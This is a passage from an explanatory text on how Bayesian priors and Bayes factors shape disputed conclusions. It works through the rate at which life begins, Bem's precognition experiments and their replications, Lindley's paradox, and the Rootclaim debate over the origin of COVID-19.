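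Climate scientists have had a similar argument about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to the climate feedback, the extra heat the planet sheds for each degree of warming. If sensitivity must lie between 1 and 10°C, a flat prior on sensitivity gives a 61% chance that it exceeds 4.5°C, while a flat prior on feedback gives 14%. Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence*, used a flat prior on feedback, tested alternatives, and combined evidence from physics, recent warming and ancient climates. They found strong evidence against values above 4.5°C and found values below 2°C hard to reconcile with any of the evidence. A later critic argued for an objective prior computed from the statistical model. Using that prior with the same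 inputs changed the result only slightly, and the critic's much lower estimate of about 2.2°C came mainly from revising the inputs. Marvel and Webb (2024), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, recommend collecting explicit priors from many experts. They also show that two published readings of the last ice age give ranges of 1.2–3.7°C and 2.6–4.7°C under the same prior, so the prior is only one source of disagreement.

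### Kipping's odds for a fast start

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution needs to produce intelligent life. Kipping treated the rate at which intelligence evolves as unknown and estimated it together with the rate at which life begins. He also looked for a conclusion that people with very different priors could share, by comparing two extreme hypotheses. Under one, life would begin almost at once if we reran the Earth's history, and under the other it would usually take far longer than it did.

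The comparison needs only two numbers. T is the time from the first oceans until the brightening Sun ends plant life, about 5.3 billion years in all. The other, t, is the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. Suppose that intelligence is slow to evolve. If life is also slow to begin, every possible pair of dates that fits within the Earth's lifespan is equally likely, and the probability of a history that matches ours is 2t²/T². If life begins at once, only the arrival of intelligence is left to chance, and the probability is t/T. Dividing the second by the first gives:

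odds in favour of a fast start = T / 2t

The formula has the same form as Spiegel and Turner's cap, with half of the Earth's habitable lifespan in place of the deadline. If intelligence evolves faster than this assumes, the odds rise, so Kipping presents the result as a minimum. (A slightly different formula applies when the first evidence of life is late, as it is for the oldest undisputed fossils.)

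The odds favoring a fast start increase as the evidence for life gets older. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, updated them after a new estimate of the age of LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. The table gives Kipping's minimum odds, then the resulting probability of a fast start for someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely and for someone who initially gave a fast start a 1% chance.

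| Earliest evidence of life | Age, in billion years | Minimum odds | From a 50% prior | From a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% | 3% |
| Layered structures, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% | 4% |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal, Australia | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 | 90% | 8% |
| Estimated age of LUCA | 4.2 | 13 to 1 | 93% | 12% |

By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 10 counts as strong evidence, and the LUCA estimate is the first to produce one. Kipping finds that the Bayes factor stays above 11 however long the Earth remains habitable, and at about 10 or higher even if some unknown civilisation arose 535 million years ago. But as Kipping acknowledges, it leaves out the prior odds between the two hypotheses. It also leaves out all the rates in between. Someone who gave a fast start a 1% chance beforehand would still think it improbable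 after the newest evidence.

The result also depends heavily on the LUCA date. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated it from genes that had already duplicated before LUCA lived. They compared how far the copies have diverged and used fossils and chemical traces to convert the differences into years. Across their 95% range, from 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago, the odds rise from about 8 to 1 to 36 to 1. The estimate is itself Bayesian, and its prior assumes LUCA is no older than roughly the collision that formed the Moon, which they date to 4.51 billion years ago.

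Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, cites a newer date for that collision, about 4.36 billion years ago. If the Earth became habitable only afterwards, life had less time to appear before LUCA, and the odds for a fast start would rise to about 19 to 1. But Moody and colleagues would also have to lower their upper limit, which could make LUCA younger and bring the odds back down. Westall also cautions that the carbon in the zircon could have come from the Earth's crust or from space, and that heat and pressure have badly distorted the Greenland rocks. If we trust only the undisputed fossils, the odds go back to about 3 to 1.

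Even if the LUCA date holds, it is evidence mainly about the Earth. Kipping points out that conditions like the early Earth's could be extremely rare, in which case life would be rare even if it always started quickly under those conditions. His 2020 analysis also gave odds of about 3 to 2 in favour of intelligence rarely evolving again.

Spiegel and Turner also point out that if the rate varies between planets that look equally suitable, observers will tend to find themselves on the ones where it is high. If life started quickly on one such planet in a thousand and practically never on the others, almost all observers would live on a planet where it started quickly. Those who concluded that it starts quickly on suitable planets in general would be wrong about nearly all of them.

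### What a second origin of life would change

Finding older rocks would raise the cap only gradually. By Kipping's formula, odds of 100 to 1 would require evidence of life within about 27 million years of the first oceans. In *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, Chen and Kipping (2018) simulated how much we could learn from earlier traces of life, from laboratory experiments and from a search for signs of life on planets around other stars. They say the search appears to be the most direct way to measure the rate at which life begins.

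Life that began independently elsewhere would be much stronger evidence, because we had to find ourselves on a planet with life but did not have to find a second one. Spiegel and Turner use Mars as an example, assuming that the rate at which life begins was the same there as on Earth, that life had half a billion years to appear, and that it did not travel between the planets. If the rate were 0.001 per billion years, the chance of life beginning on Mars in that time would be about 1 in 2,000. Finding such life would therefore favour a very fast rate over this one by about 2,000 to 1, and the evidence against even slower rates would be stronger.

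In the earlier example, such a discovery would lower the probability of a rate below 1 to about 2% under all three logarithmic priors, so the choice of lower limit would no longer matter. Under the prior that is flat in the waiting time, the probability would fall from 99.7% to about 65%, and a third independent origin would lower it to about 14%.

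## Experiments that reported evidence of precognition

In 2011 a leading psychology journal published evidence for precognition, the supposed ability to sense events that haven't happened yet. Most psychologists considered precognition very unlikely, but the evidence looked much stronger than the evidence about how readily life begins, which was too weak to bring most people's views together.

*Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in all. Most of them reversed the order of events in a familiar psychological effect. For example, practising words normally helps people remember them. In two of the experiments, participants looked at 48 words, typed the ones they could remember, and only then practised 24 words that a computer had picked at random. On average, they had remembered slightly more of the words they were about to practise than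 of the others.

In the first experiment, 100 Cornell students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer didn't choose the picture or its position until after each guess. When the picture was erotic, students guessed correctly 53.1% of the time. With other pictures, the rate was 49.8%, about what chance would produce.

Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. The average effect size across all nine was 0.22, meaning the average participant scored 0.22 standard deviations better than chance. If precognition doesn't exist and nothing went wrong with the experiments, combined results this strong would occur about once in 75 billion tries.

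### A factor of 40 and a prior of one in a million

The psychologists Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey calculated a Bayes factor from Bem's data. Medical Xpress (2011) reported their conclusion that the data should multiply anyone's odds on extrasensory perception (ESP) by about 40. Someone who started at even odds would end up at 40 to 1 in favour, or 98% sure. A sceptic who started at a million to one against would end up at 25,000 to 1 against.

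Rouder and Morey thought the sceptic's odds were appropriate because ESP has no plausible mechanism and seems to contradict well-supported theories in physics and biology. Against that background, they called a 40-fold change in the odds "negligible". The factor of 40 was their highest, and it applied to emotional pictures that weren't erotic. The factors for erotic pictures and neutral material were below 4.

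The idea that an unlikely claim needs stronger evidence is much older than these calculations. David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can't establish a miracle unless it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. In terms of probability, we should believe the witness only if a false report of this kind is less likely than the miracle.

Richard Price, who had sent Bayes's essay to the Royal Society, replied to Hume in 1767 that we readily believe reports of very improbable events, such as a newspaper's report of the winning lottery number. Suppose there are a million tickets and the newspaper prints a wrong number one time in ten. Before the draw, the odds against any particular ticket are about a million to one. But if the newspaper prints that ticket's number, we should be 90% sure that the ticket won. A mistake could have produced any of the losing numbers, so the chance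 that the newspaper would print this one by mistake was only about one in ten million.

Price also argued that uniform experience can't prove an event impossible. With a flat prior, a million successes without a failure still leave about a one in a million chance that the next attempt will fail.

These replies correct a careless version of Hume's argument, but they add little support for precognition. A false report of a lottery number could name any of a million numbers, while a mistake in a precognition experiment can easily produce the result the experimenter was looking for. The probability of precognition therefore has to be weighed against the probability of a much more common kind of error.

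### Whether a very low prior is prejudice

A believer might complain that the sceptic has decided the answer in advance, and some sceptics have. Bem cites a survey of 1,100 American college professors in which 34% of the psychologists declared such phenomena impossible, compared with 2% of the other respondents. Someone who gives precognition a probability of exactly zero can't learn from any experiment.

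A prior of one in a million is easier to defend if it rests on other evidence and if new evidence could overcome it. In *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) gave reasons for a low prior that don't depend on Bem's results. We know of no organ or brain process that could detect the future. Precognition would also be a great evolutionary advantage, so we might expect natural selection to have made it common and powerful.

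They also noted that casinos make profits. Suppose a roulette player could predict the colour as often as Bem's students located erotic pictures. Starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, the player would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million euros before going broke, even with the house's usual advantage.

This argument works less well against weaker abilities, since a player needs to be right about 51.4% of the time to break even. But players could get around this by voting. If 1,000 people were each right 51% of the time, the majority would be right 73% of the time. A believer could still reply that precognition works only in some settings, but would then need to explain why it works in a laboratory and not in a casino, where people have much more reason to use it.

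Bem accepts that the lack of a theory justifies demanding extraordinary evidence, but he doesn't think it justifies rejecting all evidence in advance. He points out that scientists have often discovered a phenomenon decades or centuries before anyone could explain it. This is a good argument against a prior of zero, but it doesn't determine how low the prior should be. To judge that, we would also need to know how many apparent discoveries of this kind turned out to be mistakes.

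An exact prior for precognition is hard to defend. Wagenmakers and colleagues used 10⁻²⁰ to illustrate their argument and said they weren't trying to measure their beliefs precisely. The continued profits of casinos and the absence of a mechanism are reasons for a low prior, but they don't determine whether it should be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻²⁰. Someone who starts at 10⁻²⁰ needs evidence 100 trillion times as strong to reach the same conclusion as someone who starts at 10⁻⁶.

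One way to choose a prior is to work backwards, a method that E. T. Jaynes credits to I. J. Good in his chapter *Queer uses for probability theory*. We imagine some evidence, ask how much of it would bring us to even odds, and calculate the implied prior. For example, someone who would need four independent sets of results to reach even odds, each with a Bayes factor of 40, has a prior of about one in 2.6 million. A fifth set would make that person about 98% sure of precognition.

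Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated that about 2,000 participants could overcome even the prior of 10⁻²⁰ if they performed as well as those in Bem's first experiment. The Bayes factor would be about 10²⁴, giving odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favour of precognition. But the calculation assumes that the experiment is free of errors.

### When striking results are better evidence of error

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of the same chapter, Jaynes explained why that assumption matters so much. He discussed a woman who tried to identify which of five cards another person was looking at. She was right in 25.36% of 37,100 trials, compared with the 20% expected by chance. This result would be about 10¹³⁶ times more probable if she had a telepathic ability that made her right 25.36% of the time than if she were guessing.

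If telepathy and chance were the only possible explanations, this evidence would make telepathy more probable than chance for almost any prior above zero. Jaynes still didn't believe in her telepathy. He gave it a nonzero probability, but he considered many other explanations, including deception, more plausible, and the data did nothing to rule them out.

Suppose a sceptic assigns prior probabilities of one in a million to precognition, 1% to an error that would produce the same results, and the remaining 99% to a sound experiment in which only chance is at work. Error here includes faulty equipment, selective reporting and fraud. The table shows the sceptic's probabilities when precognition and error predict the data equally well.

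| How much better than chance they predict the data | Chance | Error | Precognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data | 99% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 40 times | 71% | 29% | 1 in 35,000 |
| 10,000 times | 1% | 99% | 1 in 10,100 |
| 1 billion times | 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

More striking data rule out chance but don't help the sceptic choose between error and precognition. Error was 10,000 times as probable as precognition before the experiment and remains so afterwards, so the probability of precognition can't rise above about one in 10,000. Repeating the experiment won't help either if the same error could affect every repetition.

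Jaynes's suspicion of deception was reasonable. Mrs Stewart's results came from experiments by the English parapsychologist Samuel Soal, and in 1978 Betty Markwick published strong evidence that Soal had manipulated data from his experiments with another participant.

The same evidence can also shift people's beliefs in opposite directions. Suppose a careful laboratory reports success 80% of the time if precognition exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't, while a careless one reports success half the time either way. A believer and a sceptic both start 90% sure that a particular laboratory is careful, but the believer gives precognition a 90% probability and the sceptic gives it one in a million. When the laboratory reports a success, the believer becomes 93% sure that it is careful, while the sceptic's confidence falls to 47%. The sceptic will then give less weight to the laboratory's next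 success, so the two may find it harder to agree about precognition.

An error can be likely even without fraud. Wagenmakers and colleagues objected that Bem's first experiment tested five kinds of pictures (erotic, romantic, positive, negative and neutral). If each kind had an independent 5% chance of producing a false positive, 23% of such experiments would produce at least one. Bem had described the erotic pictures as his main test, but his critics doubted that he would have dismissed a striking result with another kind.

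Even with a false-alarm rate of 23%, the chance of eight or more successes in nine experiments would be only about 1 in 20,000. But researchers can make several such choices at once, and Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn showed in 2011 that combining four common ones could raise the rate to 61%. The chance of at least eight successes would then be about 8%, compared with 1 in 3 billion at the nominal rate of 5%.

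This doesn't show that Bem made those choices. In his defence, he and his co-authors pointed out that four of the nine experiments repeated others in the set. But data files he later shared indicate that two of the nine combined smaller data sets, which his article hadn't mentioned. Flexible analysis at least plausibly produced many of the results, and a sceptic only needs to find this explanation more likely than precognition.

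To get past the limit in the table, researchers must make error less likely. If better safeguards reduced the prior probability of error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, strong results could raise the probability of precognition to 9%. Wagenmakers and colleagues therefore recommended that researchers fix every choice before collecting data, publish their materials, and work with a sceptic. They quoted the chemist George Price, who wrote in 1955 that parapsychology needed a demonstration that would convince "the most hostile, pig-headed, and skeptical of critics".

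### The replications

Bem had asked other researchers to repeat his experiments. Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (*Correcting the Past*, 2012) repeated the two word-memory experiments seven times with 3,289 participants. Only one of the seven gave a significant result in favour of precognition, with a P value of 0.04. If precognition doesn't exist, the chance of at least one such result in seven attempts is about 30%. Overall, participants remembered the words they later practised almost exactly as often as the other words.

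To check whether participants working online practised the words properly, Galak and colleagues had 69 people practise before the memory test instead of after it. All but one remembered more practised words than unpractised ones, and that person remembered the same number of each. The method could therefore detect an ordinary effect of practice.

Galak and colleagues also combined Bem's results with those of every replication they could find. The average effect size was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.09. The average was 0.29 in Bem's two experiments and 0.02 in everyone else's. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, a page in a database of replications, lists eight published attempts to repeat Bem's work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results.

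The Transparent Psi Project repeated the curtain experiment with much stronger safeguards. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) report in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* that 29 researchers, including Bem, agreed on the design in advance. Of these, 15 favoured the ESP interpretation and 14 didn't. The software published the results on a public website during the experiment, so nobody could quietly discard an unwelcome result or change the analysis.

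Ten laboratories tested 2,115 people, who guessed correctly in 49.89% of 37,836 trials with erotic pictures. Participants in Bem's original experiment guessed correctly in 53.1% of 1,560 such trials.

Kekecs and colleagues had chosen three priors for the success rate if precognition is real. One was flat between 50% and 100%, another came from Bem's original result, and the third, which favours small effects, was based on one Bem had proposed. Calculated directly, the Bayes factors in favour of chance are about 210, 180 and 72. The priors affect how strong the evidence is, but all three lead to the same conclusion.

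A later audit found some departures from the plan, including an incomplete server log and an auditor with links to a participating laboratory. In a correction, Kekecs and colleagues wrote that these problems were unlikely to have affected the conclusions, but could have cast doubt on a positive result. Jaynes's argument explains the difference, because an error that creates false successes is a serious alternative to precognition as an explanation when participants succeed, but it can't explain why they did no better than chance.

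The replications should change even a believer's mind. Suppose someone started at even odds and moved to 40 to 1 in favour of precognition after Bem's experiments. The project's smallest Bayes factor, 72 in favour of chance, moves those odds to nearly 2 to 1 against. With a similar prior on the effect size, the data from Galak and colleagues favour chance by about 17 to 1, moving the odds to about 30 to 1 against. The sceptic is now at about 30 million to 1 against. Their odds still differ by a factor of a million, but both now think precognition is unlikely.

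This calculation treats precognition as a single ability that all the experiments tested. A believer could say that the ability is rare, or shows up only under conditions that the replications missed. Kekecs and colleagues accept that their results can't rule this out. They calculated that if the true success rate were only 50.2%, their study would wrongly favour chance more than half the time. But the weaker or more elusive the ability is supposed to be, the less Bem's original results support it.

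### How large an effect to expect

Before the replications, researchers had also disagreed about the prior for how large the effect would be if precognition exists. We need this prior to calculate a Bayes factor, just as we needed one for the coin's unknown bias. Different choices of this prior led to very different Bayes factors from Bem's data.

Wagenmakers and colleagues used a default prior meant to represent a lack of knowledge about the effect. It was a Cauchy distribution (a curve with very long tails) centred on an effect size of zero. They found that one of ten tests gave "substantial" evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six were close to neutral.

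In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* (2011), Bem, Utts and Johnson objected that this prior was unrealistic. It gives a 57% probability to effects of 0.8 or more, which psychologists usually call large, and a 6% probability to effects above 10. Precognition that strong would be obvious without an experiment. Effects in psychology are typically between 0.2 and 0.3, and earlier experiments on telepathy and similar abilities had reported effects of about that size. Bem and colleagues therefore used a bell curve centred on zero, with a 90% probability that the effect was no larger than 0.5 in either direction.

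The table compares some of the Bayes factors in favour of precognition.

| Experiment | Bem and colleagues' prior | Wagenmakers and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1, curtains | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 7, boredom | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 8, word memory | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| 9, word memory | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| All nine, multiplied together | 13,669 | 0.63 |

In any one experiment, the two priors give results that differ by a factor of less than 4. When the results of all nine experiments are multiplied together, they differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The sceptic who started at a million to one against precognition would finish at about 73 to 1 against with the first prior and 1.6 million to 1 against with the second.

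Multiplying the Bayes factors exaggerates the disagreement, because it treats the effect size in each experiment as unrelated to the others. If the effect is the same in all of them, each experiment should narrow the prior for the next. Suppose four experiments with 100 participants each find an effect of 0.2, and the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each experiment has a Bayes factor of 0.72, and multiplying the four gives 0.27, which favours no effect. Analysing all 400 participants together gives a Bayes factor of 146, which favours an effect.

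The same thing happens with Bem's data. If we take all nine results at face value and assume a single effect size, the data favour precognition by millions to one even under the Cauchy prior. Rouder and Morey assumed a common effect size within each type of material, but their figure was only about 40 to one. It was lower because they counted some unsuccessful tests that Bem's summary had left out and excluded three experiments they found hard to interpret. The choice of which results to trust therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of prior.

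Bem and colleagues were right that precognition, if it exists, is unlikely to have enormous effects. But they based their prior partly on earlier parapsychology experiments, which may have had the same problems as Bem's. They also noted that Wagenmakers and colleagues had checked their conclusions only with other wide priors. A Cauchy prior with 90% of its probability below 0.5 would have given a combined factor of 1,964. Wagenmakers and colleagues replied in *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* that their arguments still held and their own checks supported the sceptical conclusion.

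### Why a wide prior can favour no effect

A wide prior on the size of an effect can turn strong evidence for the effect into evidence against it, even though such a prior seems cautious. This happens because a Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and a hypothesis that allows almost any effect size assigns little probability to any particular one.

Suppose an experiment gives an estimate that is z standard errors from zero. One hypothesis is that the true effect is exactly zero. The other is that it comes from a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of r standard errors. Under the first hypothesis, the estimate varies only because of random error, so its variance is 1 in squared standard errors. Under the second, the true effect varies as well, so the variance is 1 + r². Dividing the height of the second bell curve at z by the height of the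 first gives:

Bayes factor for an effect = [1 / √(1 + r²)] × exp[(z² / 2) × r² / (1 + r²)]

The first part is a penalty for spreading the prior widely, and the second is a reward for fitting the estimate better than zero does. Their values for a result three standard errors from zero are as follows.

| Width of the prior, in standard errors | Penalty | Reward | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
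| 10 | 0.1 | 86 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 90 | 0.09 |

With the first prior, the Bayes factor favours an effect by about 9 to 1. With the second it is nearly neutral, and with the third it favours no effect by about 11 to 1. The reward can't rise above 90, but the penalty keeps growing as the prior gets wider. A completely flat prior over an unlimited range would make the Bayes factor zero, whatever the data.

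A frequentist test would reject the hypothesis of no effect in all three cases, because chance alone produces a result this far from zero only about once in 370 tries. The conflict between the two methods is called Lindley's paradox, after the statistician Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. In the same year, Maurice Bartlett drew attention to the role of the prior's width, and that part of the problem is often called Bartlett's paradox. Bem and colleagues call the conflict the Lindley–Jeffreys paradox because Harold Jeffreys had noticed it earlier.

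The paradox can also arise when the prior is fixed. As a sample grows, the standard error shrinks, so the prior covers more standard errors. If the result stays exactly three standard errors from zero, the P value stays the same, but the Bayes factor moves towards no effect because the estimated effect is shrinking. In a huge study, three standard errors may be a tiny difference, which is unlikely under a hypothesis that gives most of its weight to much larger effects.

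The prior's width affects a Bayes factor however much data we collect. With enough data, different priors give nearly the same estimate of an effect, but a Bayes factor also depends on how much probability the prior gave to the range of effects that fit the data. A prior ten times as wide as another gives roughly a tenth as much probability to a small range near zero.

For example, suppose the observed effect size is 0.2 and two people use bell-curve priors with standard deviations of 0.3 and 3. With 100 participants, their Bayes factors for an effect are 1.9 and 0.25, so they disagree about which hypothesis the data favour. With 400 participants, the factors are about 395 and 50. They now agree that the data favour an effect, but one factor is still about 8 times the other, and that ratio would be about the same with a million participants. If there is an effect, more data will eventually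 persuade both people, but the person with the wider prior will need more of it.

Some statisticians object to the whole comparison because it puts a lump of probability on an effect of exactly zero, which they think prejudges the result. If both hypotheses start at even odds, the widest prior in the table leaves a 92% probability that the effect is exactly zero. If we remove the lump but keep the same data and the same wide bell curve, there is a 99.9% probability that the effect has the same sign as the estimate.

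The objection is strongest in fields where nobody expects an effect to be exactly zero. Almost any drug or teaching method probably has some effect, even if it is tiny. A lump of prior probability at zero is easier to defend for precognition, because known physics gives us a reason to expect no effect at all. But a small flaw in an experiment can still shift the success rate slightly away from 50%. A large enough experiment would detect that shift, and rejecting a rate of exactly 50% would then tell us little about precognition.

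Cosmologists recently disagreed in a similar way about whether dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, changes over time. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team combined its map of galaxies with measurements of the oldest light in the universe, and reported a preference for changing dark energy at 3.1 standard errors. Later that year, Ong, Yallup and Handley calculated a Bayes factor for the same combination that slightly favoured constant dark energy, by about 1.8 to 1. The model with changing dark energy has two extra unknown quantities, each with a flat prior. If both priors were half as wide but still covered the values the data favour, the Bayes factor would shift by a factor of about four and favour changing dark energy instead. Adding supernova observations from the Dark Energy Survey raised DESI's figure to 4.2 standard errors,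 and the Bayesian analysis then favoured changing dark energy too. But in November 2025 the survey's scientists recalibrated their supernova data, which reduced DESI's figure from 4.2 to 3.2.

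## The COVID-19 origins debate, argued with stated probabilities

Unlike the precognition experiments, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic can't be repeated. The evidence about its origin consists of hospital records, genetic sequences, maps and a grant proposal. None of it has an agreed likelihood, so anyone applying Bayes' theorem has to estimate the likelihoods as well as the prior.

The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Many early patients had links to the Huanan seafood market, which also sold live wild animals. Wuhan is also home to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a major centre for research on bat coronaviruses. The debate is over whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people, probably through the wildlife trade, or escaped from the laboratory by accident.

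Nobody has proved either explanation. The fact-checking site Lenz, citing a June 2025 World Health Organization assessment, reports that the main scientific reviews conclude the origin is unresolved but more likely natural. Some intelligence agencies consider a laboratory accident plausible, with low or moderate confidence and no direct proof. The physicist Michael Weissman, who leans towards a laboratory origin himself, lists the CIA, the FBI and Britain's MI6 in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* among the bodies that lean at least somewhat the same way.

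### A $100,000 debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim to settle disputed questions with explicit Bayesian calculations. He offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, including that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer who had researched the question in his own time, accepted the bet. He was more than 90% sure of a natural origin.

They agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate took place over three long video sessions, on the early cases, the virus's genome and how to combine the evidence. In each session both sides presented their arguments, then answered questions from the judges and each other.

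In early 2024 both judges decided in favour of Miller, but Wilf did not change his mind. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed the result partly on his own caution. He had avoided extreme probabilities and Miller had not, so when the judges couldn't settle a point and ended up between the two men's estimates, the compromise favoured Miller.

### Turning the question into numbers

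Rootclaim's *What is the source of COVID-19 (SARS-CoV-2)?* (2020) shows how the method works. Before looking at the details, Rootclaim gave a natural origin a 78% probability and the accidental release of an engineered virus 0.7%, which makes the odds about 111 to 1 against the laboratory. (The rest went to a bioweapon and to a natural virus that researchers had caught while collecting samples.)

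Rootclaim then estimated a Bayes factor for each piece of evidence. The outbreak's location in Wuhan favoured a laboratory origin by 20 to 1, and two unusual features of the genome favoured it by 8 to 1 each. The absence of whistleblowers and other expected traces counted against it by 2.4 to 1. Together, the factors multiplied the odds of a laboratory origin by about 3,200. Rootclaim's final probabilities were 89% for a laboratory origin and 3.2% for a natural one.

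During and after the debate, several people published calculations of this kind. The blogger Scott Alexander put six of them into a common format. They came from the two debaters, the two judges, Alexander himself and another viewer, Daniel Filan. The table groups their inputs. Each factor multiplies (×) or divides (÷) the odds in favour of a laboratory origin.

| | Starting odds for a laboratory | Market and early cases | Virus's genome | Laboratory's means and plans | Other evidence | Final odds |
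|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf | 80 to 1 | ÷ 2 | × 50 | ÷ 5 | × 1.3 | 530 to 1 for a laboratory |
| Stansifer | 128 to 1 | ÷ 2,000 | × 40 | ÷ 330 | ÷ 10 | 1,300 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Van Treuren | 165 to 1 | ÷ 1,000 | × 4.3 | ÷ 2,000 | × 10 | 290 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Alexander | 16 to 1 | ÷ 2,200 | × 25 | ÷ 6 | × 2 | 17 to 1 for a natural origin |
| Filan | 5 to 1 | ÷ 160 | × 24 | ÷ 25 | × 1.3 | 25 to 1 for a natural origin |
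| Miller | 4.4 to 1 | ÷ 270 million | ÷ 200 | ÷ 1 billion | ÷ 40 | 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 for a natural origin |

Miller's figures do not reflect what he believed. During the debate, Wilf had mentioned odds of 700 million to one in favor of a laboratory origin, to show where the evidence would lead with no allowance for human error. Alexander (2024), in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, explains that Miller responded by "trolling" Wilf with even more extreme odds on the other side.

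All six sets of starting odds favour a laboratory because they already include the fact that the pandemic began in Wuhan and rest on the assumption that the Institute was working on this virus. Wilf, for example, assumed that a natural coronavirus pandemic happens once in 20 years and has a 1.5% chance of starting in Wuhan, so the chance of a natural pandemic starting there is 0.075% a year. He put the chance of the Institute leaking the virus at 15% a year and the chance of a leak causing a pandemic at 40%, so the chance of a pandemic from a leak is 6% a year, 80 times the chance of a natural one starting in Wuhan.

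Van Treuren's starting odds are 165 to 1 for a laboratory origin. Doubts about whether the Institute had the virus enter the calculation later, under its means and plans. Moving those doubts into the starting odds would change them to about 12 to 1 against a laboratory origin and leave the final odds the same. We therefore can't compare priors to tell who started out biased unless we know which facts each prior includes.

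The distinction between prior and evidence still helps to explain disagreements between experts. *Recasting the Debate on COVID-19 Origins in Bayesian Terms* (Fairfield, 2022) describes some experts who consider the case for a natural origin closed, and others who find the evidence weak but concede that knowledge of earlier epidemics favours a natural origin. Both groups may lean the same way, but the second relies on the prior.

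### What the disagreement was about

Most of the gap between Wilf and the others comes from the factors they assigned to the market and early cases. If Stansifer had used Wilf's factor, his final odds for a natural origin would have been about 1.3 to 1 instead of 1,300 to 1. With the same factor, Van Treuren, Filan and Alexander would have favoured a laboratory origin by about 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 66 to 1 respectively. If Wilf had used Stansifer's factor, he would have favoured a natural origin by about 2 to 1.

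A Bayes factor compares two probabilities, and Wilf and the judges roughly agreed about one of them. If a natural pandemic began in Wuhan, they gave it a 15% to 40% chance of starting at the Huanan market. They disagreed about the chance that the first known cases would be at the market if the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Wilf put it at about 10%, van Treuren at 4 in 10,000, and Stansifer at 1 in 10,000.

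The lowest figure comes from Miller's argument that an escaped virus could have surfaced anywhere in Wuhan, where about one in 10,000 people worked at the market. Wilf replied that a crowded, cold and damp market is a likely place for an outbreak to take off, wherever the virus came from. He pointed out that when China had almost no COVID-19, several new outbreaks appeared first in seafood markets, including Xinfadi in Beijing. Miller answered that infected goods had started those outbreaks, and Alexander cites Chinese research that traced the one at Xinfadi to imported salmon. Weissman lowers the factor to about 20 to 1, citing the market outbreaks in other Asian cities.

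The other large disagreement was about whether the Institute had an undisclosed virus similar enough to SARS-CoV-2 to serve as its starting point. No virus on the Institute's published lists was similar enough, and the closest known relative, BANAL-52, was reported only after the pandemic began. Van Treuren gave a 1% chance that the Institute had such a virus. Wilf and Stansifer gave 50%, since laboratories often have unpublished samples.

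By contrast, everyone in the table except Miller thought the genome favoured a laboratory origin, by a factor of between about 4 and 50. The main reason was the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the virus that allows a human enzyme to cut its spike protein and helps it infect cells. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In 2018 the Institute had joined American researchers in a proposal to add such sites to bat coronaviruses, though the project did not get funding. Miller argued that no engineer would have chosen this particular site.

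Writing the numbers down therefore replaced a vague dispute with two fairly specific questions: how often an outbreak from elsewhere first shows up in a market, and how likely the Institute was to have an undisclosed close relative of the virus.

### Whether it changed anyone's mind

Some people did change their minds. Alexander went from close to 50–50 before the debate to 90% sure of a natural origin afterwards. The probability in Manifold's betting market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* fell by 13 percentage points when the debate came out and by another 12 after Alexander wrote about it. It stood at 25% in April 2026. Wilf moved slightly in the other direction, from Rootclaim's original 89% for a laboratory origin to 94%.

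It is less clear whether the calculations persuaded anyone. Both judges treated theirs as a supplement to long written arguments, and Stansifer doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate. Alexander's first calculation contained errors and put the probability of a natural origin at 99.999%. He planned to ignore it and keep his own estimate of about 90%. The corrected calculation gave about 94%, and he still kept his estimate. His opinion came from the arguments, and the calculation had little influence on it.

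The conclusions did not converge much either. The six results in the table span 23 orders of magnitude. Without Miller's, the highest and lowest still differ by a factor of about 700,000. Without Wilf's as well, they differ by a factor of nearly 80, which is enough to move a probability from 10% to 90%.

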